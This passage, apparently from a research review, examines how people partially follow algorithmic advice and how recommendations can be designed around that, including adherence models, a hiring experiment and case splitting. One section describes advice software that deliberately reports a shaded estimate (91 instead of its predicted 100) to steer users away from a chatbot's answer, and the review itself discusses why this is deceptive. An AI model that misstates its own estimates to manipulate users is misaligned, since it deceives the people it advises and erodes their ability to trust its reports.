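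De Véricourt and Gurkan did not test the model on real doctors, but many of the people in earlier sections face the same obstacle. Bail judges get no feedback on the people they detain, whether they followed the tool or overrode it, so experience alone is unlikely to correct their view of the tool. This lack of feedback also limits how much Dietvorst and colleagues' results can explain, since people can't lose confidence in an algorithm over errors they never see.

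### When people with AI beat either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

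This result could arise if people follow the AI only some of the time. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person in 70. If the person switches to the AI's answer in a random half of the cases where they disagree, they will get about 80 right, which is better than working alone but worse than always copying the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination of person and AI did worse than the AI alone in experiments where the AI was better, but did better than either alone where people were better. Random following could explain the first result but not the second. If the person were right in 90 cases and the AI in 70, following the AI half the time at random would also give 80, which is worse than the person alone. People who are good at a task therefore seem to be fairly good at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

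Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people had to make decisions, and did significantly better when they had to create something, such as a text. Far fewer experiments tested creative tasks, so that result is less certain. AI has improved greatly since mid-2023 and is now better than people at more of these tasks, so the losses are probably more common today unless people have also become more willing to defer to AI.

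This is consistent with Berger and colleagues' more recent analysis, in which people would have done better by simply obeying the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when AI assistance helps and when it harms. In its model, a person has private information but may combine it badly with the AI's recommendation. One such mistake is correlation neglect, in which the person, like the radiologists, double-counts evidence they share with the AI.

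### From paid tasks to real work

Most participants in these experiments were students or people doing short online tasks for small payments. In the 2015 airline experiments, online participants earned $1 and could win up to $1 more. Choosing their own prediction over the model's cost them less than 20 cents on average. Nobody had a supervisor who might blame them for a bad decision, or a customer they had to explain it to.

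Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had the same data as the model and no private information, so overriding a more accurate model would usually make their forecasts worse. But a hotel manager or a child welfare worker may have important information that the software lacks, and the experiments can't show that their overrides are mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that tight limits on adjustments may not improve accuracy when forecasters have such knowledge. Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments are closer to real work because participants had information that the algorithm lacked.

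The percentages are also unlikely to carry over to a workplace. Even with the same forecasting task, 32 percent of participants in a laboratory experiment chose the model they couldn't adjust, compared with 47 percent in an online experiment. Allowing adjustments had a more consistent effect, substantially raising the share who chose the model in both experiments.

Surveys of professionals show low use of algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which only 31 percent of 183 clinical psychologists used them to make clinical predictions. But a psychologist might not use an algorithm because nobody has provided one or because it doesn't fit the patient. An experiment that gives everyone a suitable model removes both reasons.

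## Designing recommendations for people who follow only some of them

Developers usually build a tool to recommend whatever would be best if everyone followed it. When people follow only some recommendations, different advice may lead to better results. At Alibaba's warehouses, software told workers which box to use for each order but did not account for goods that fold or compress, and workers often chose another box. Sun and colleagues identified orders where a worker was more likely than not to overrule the software, and changed the recommended box for those. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026) report in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that overrides fell by 19 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent. They propose a more general method that includes how often people will follow the advice in the calculation that produces it.

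### A treatment worth starting only if the doctor continues it

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a person makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation they face next. They have a usual policy, meaning what they would do in every situation if left alone. At each step they follow the recommendation with probability p, their adherence, and otherwise do what they usually do:

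policy carried out = p × recommended policy + (1 − p) × usual policy

Here p corresponds to a switch rate, not an agreement rate, since nobody can observe adherence when the recommendation and the habit coincide.

Suppose that starting a treatment and continuing it is worth 10, starting and then stopping is worth −10, and never starting is worth 0. Left alone, a doctor never starts this treatment, and would stop it if someone else had started it. The best policy is plainly "start, then continue". If a tool recommends that, the doctor starts with probability p and then continues with probability p, so the advice is worth

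p × [10p − 10(1 − p)] = p(20p − 10)

| Adherence (p) | Value of advising "start, then continue" | Value if the doctor follows both steps or neither |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | −0.8 | 4 |
| 0.25 | −1.25 | 2.5 |

When p is below 0.5, the better advice is not to start. The doctor would have done no harm alone, but advice to start leads her into a situation that she handles badly. More adherence can also reduce the value, which falls as p rises from 0 to 0.25.

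The last column shows how much the results depend on assuming that the doctor decides afresh at each step. If she decides once per patient whether to trust the tool, the advice is worth 10p and never does harm. Someone who measured only the overall adherence rate couldn't tell which way a doctor decides.

### When adherence changes the best advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence above zero and below 100 percent, there are problems in which recommending the best policy leaves people worse off than no advice, and that this loss can be arbitrarily large. Advice that takes adherence into account never does worse than no advice, because the tool can always recommend what the person would have done anyway. Its value also never falls as adherence rises, so the perverse effect in the table disappears once the designer adjusts the advice for adherence.

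Recommendations often need no adjustment for partial adherence. If adherence is close enough to 100 percent, the policy that would be best under full adherence is still the best one to recommend. Adherence also makes no difference to the advice when one decision doesn't affect the next, as when treating one patient has no effect on other patients. It matters when decisions affect later ones, as in several days of sepsis treatment, or in Zara's clearance sales, where a manager who cuts a price this week can't raise it again.

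Even when decisions are made in sequence, how much is lost by ignoring adherence depends on the person's habits. In a simulation of a machine that wears out and a manager whose habit is never to repair it, ignoring adherence lost up to 13 percent of the achievable value, but nothing once the manager followed at least 88 percent of recommendations. In a simplified medical problem with three possible drug doses, it lost up to 6.5 percent if the doctor's habit was always to give the low dose, less than 1 percent if it was the medium dose, and almost nothing if it was the high dose. These models are stylized, so the percentages are not estimates of what a real hospital would lose.

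A designer rarely knows p exactly, but a lower limit is enough to guard against the worst case. If adherence is between 40 and 80 percent, the cautious choice is to design for 40. In the treatment example, that means advising against starting, which gives up 4.8 per patient if adherence turns out to be 80 percent.

### Advice for the cases people get wrong

The mixture model assumes that people depart from the advice at random, so it leaves out those who override it because they know something the algorithm doesn't. When people follow advice selectively, the best advice can change even if each decision is independent of the others.

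McLaughlin and Spiess use their classification of how managers respond to advice, described earlier, to design the advice itself. Once they rule out perverse responses, the effect of a recommendation depends only on what the manager would decide without it and whether she would comply with it. A "hire" recommendation changes the result only for applicants she would reject without it but hire with it. The designer should therefore consider the average quality of those applicants. Applicants she would have hired anyway should not count toward that average, however good they are, although an ordinary prediction model would include them.

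They tested this in an online experiment in which 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about fictional applicants. Participants could see the job an applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, while the algorithm used the type but not the job. All engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60 percent of sales applicants and 40 percent of communications applicants. Either piece of information, used perfectly on its own, would have given the right answer 76 percent of the time.

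The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of its members were good. The "complementary" algorithm applied the same rule but left out the engineers, on the assumption that participants didn't need help with them. Two other versions gave no recommendation for two of the five types. (The last column is calculated from the published error rates of participants who had no algorithm.)

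| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Decisions against the recommendation | Correct if people had followed every recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% | 76% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% | 72% |
| Predictive, silent on two types | 78.8% | 23.5% | about 75% |
| Complementary, silent on two types | 80.1% | 28.2% | about 71% |

The predictive and complementary algorithms gave different advice about only one personality type, type E. Three of the five type E candidates were good, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring all five. But two of the good candidates were engineers, whom participants were likely to hire whatever the algorithm recommended. Only one of the remaining three candidates was good, so the complementary algorithm's advice not to hire type E was better for the candidates participants were unsure about. Participants made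 more accurate decisions with the complementary algorithm, although it was less accurate by itself. They also overrode it more often, so a company that chose its software by how often people followed it would have picked the predictive algorithm, which led to less accurate decisions.

A perfectly logical participant would have done best with the last version in the table, getting 24 of the 25 applicants (96 percent) right. Real participants got 80 percent right, no better than with the simpler complementary algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess attribute this to erratic decisions when no recommendation appeared and to the rule's complexity. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 incorrectly answered at least one question about how it worked. The results were stronger among those who answered every question correctly.

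The designers in the experiment had the advantage of knowing in advance which applicants participants could judge for themselves. An employer would have to infer this from past decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning from people's mistakes by recommending an action only where people working alone often choose the opposite, and are wrong often enough that reversing those choices would help on average. If rejecting a good applicant is as serious an error as hiring a bad one, the tool should recommend hiring from a group when 60 percent of the applicants managers reject from it would have been good, but not when only 30 percent would have been.

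They prove that this rule is the safest available under certain assumptions. One is that people are at least as likely to accept advice when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right. Most of the evidence from earlier sections is compatible with that, though the Nigerian health workers barely met the condition. Another is that the tool doesn't make people's own decisions worse, but people who rely on a tool may well put less effort into them. Using the rule also requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. Employers never find this out, just as bail courts never find out how the defendants they detain would have behaved if released.

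### Adherence that changes

If a designer measures adherence only once and adjusts the advice to it, the measurement may soon be out of date. Suppose that doctors in the treatment example follow 80 percent of recommendations at first, but 40 percent after months of alerts have tired them. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the immediate effect is 4.8, the habituation effect is −5.6, and the overall effect is their sum, −0.8, so advice that looked beneficial in a short trial would later do harm.

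To detect this, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. Comparing new users with long-standing users in the same month isolates the effect of experience. A common alternative is to show the tool on randomly chosen cases. In simulations, this gave biased results whether users grew more deferential, more tired of alerts or better at judging the advice. The proposed trial avoids the bias, but its estimates can be less precise.

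Changing the advice can also change how readily people follow it. People may follow a recommended dose more readily if it is close to their usual one, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to cover this. A harder problem is that people interpret each recommendation in light of all the others. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a recommendation to hire someone means little if the tool recommends hiring everybody. Adherence measured under the old advice may therefore not apply to new advice designed around it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suspect that a full model of how advice and adherence affect each other would be impossible to solve for long sequences of decisions. In practice, a company would have to measure adherence again after each redesign.

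### Competing with a second AI

An employee who gets a recommendation from her company's software may also ask a chatbot. Liu and Sinchaisri study what the software should recommend when it can predict the chatbot's answer (by asking it the same question, for instance) but can't tell whether the employee will consult the chatbot. In their model, she takes a weighted average of her own estimate and whatever advice she receives, much as people do in laboratory experiments, and the software gets the best result by shifting its recommendation away from the chatbot's answer.

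Suppose that a city's software correctly predicts 100 applications for a grant. The employee using it also expects 100, and the estimate from a chatbot she may consult is 130. She averages all the numbers she has. If she always consults the chatbot, the software should show her 70, because the average of 100, 70 and 130 is 100. If she never consults it, the software should show her 100. If there is a 50% chance that she consults it, the best single number to show in the model is about 91, which makes her final estimate about 95 without the chatbot and 107 with it.

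No single number is right both when she consults the chatbot and when she doesn't, so some error remains whenever the adviser is unsure which she will do. The error is largest at an intermediate chance of consultation, here 60 percent. It also grows as she trusts the chatbot more. Once her trust is very high, the adviser has little reason to lean at all, because leaning barely affects her.

The benefit in this example depends on how errors are measured. With honest advice of 100, she is exactly right without the chatbot and 10 too high with it, an average error of 5. The shaded advice raises the average error to almost 6. It does better only because the model squares errors, which gives large ones more weight, and it makes employees who relied on the software alone less accurate.

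Liu and Sinchaisri also tried a cruder version of leaning in their forecasting game. The adjustment would have exactly canceled the second AI's error if participants had weighted the two AIs equally and ignored their own first guess. But when participants saw both AIs, they kept about a third of the weight on their first guess. The adjustment lowered their average error but did not eliminate it. The experiment was small and used advice written in advance, so it shows that leaning can help but not how much it would help at work.

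### Whether shaded advice is deceptive

Software that predicts 100 applications but reports 91 to influence users is misleading, because they think 91 is its estimate. This objection holds even when the intentions are good. The target in Liu and Sinchaisri's model can be the truth, but it can equally be an institution's own objective, in which case the same formula would steer employees toward whatever the institution prefers.

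The method also depends on people not noticing the shading. Liu and Sinchaisri assume that the employee takes each recommendation at face value. An employee who discovered the shading might discount the advice, like the managers in the hotel pricing model, or stop using the software. Liu and Sinchaisri consider two milder strategies. In one, the adviser is penalized for departing from a reference number, so it shades less. In the other, it gives unshaded advice and works to increase its credibility.

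However, designers can adapt advice to its users openly. Participants in the hiring experiment could see exactly which personality types led to which recommendation, and those who understood the rule benefited more. The complementary algorithm was openly presented as addressing a narrower question than whether an applicant was good. A tool for the hesitant doctor could be equally transparent. "Don't start" would mislead her if she took it as a judgment of the treatment, but "start only if you will continue" is true and might change the habit that caused the problem.

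### Giving whole cases to one or the other

An organization can let the algorithm decide some cases and people decide the rest. This prevents people from mixing their own judgment with the algorithm's, so the organization doesn't have to predict how they would do it. In the treatment example, a doctor who follows each step 40 percent of the time produces an average of −0.8. If the algorithm managed 40 percent of patients from start to finish and the doctor managed the others, the average would be 4, because nobody would start a treatment and then abandon it.

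How well splitting cases between people and an algorithm works depends on who can tell which cases each should decide. The silent version of the predictive hiring algorithm gave advice on three of the five personality types. If the algorithm had decided those cases and people had decided the rest alone, they would have got about 75 percent right, less than the 78.8 percent participants got right when they could override the algorithm. Splitting the cases by job could have raised accuracy to as much as 88 percent, with people deciding on engineers and the complementary algorithm deciding on everyone else. But the algorithm had no information about the job, so someone else would have had to sort the cases. Splitting is easier in radiology, where the AI's certainty indicates which X-rays it can read alone.

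Splitting cases between a person and an AI also affects how hard the person works. In the simple version of Athey and colleagues' model described earlier, a person who shares a task with an AI makes less effort as the AI improves. If the AI finds the right project 90 percent of the time, the person's own chance of finding it drops to 10 percent, and the pair succeeds in 91 percent of cases, only one percentage point more than the AI alone. A person who expects no help with her share of the cases doesn't have this reason to work less. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer who needs the person's effort is more likely to give the person authority over the decision, and may invest less in the AI's reliability or adopt a biased AI.

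If an algorithm decides some cases alone and people decide the rest, nobody checks the algorithm's decisions. In Allegheny County, faulty data gave families scores that were too low, but call workers still investigated many of them. They could not have done so if the tool had screened out low-scoring calls by itself. In Europe, decisions that the algorithm makes alone would also come under Article 22 of the GDPR if they seriously affect someone.
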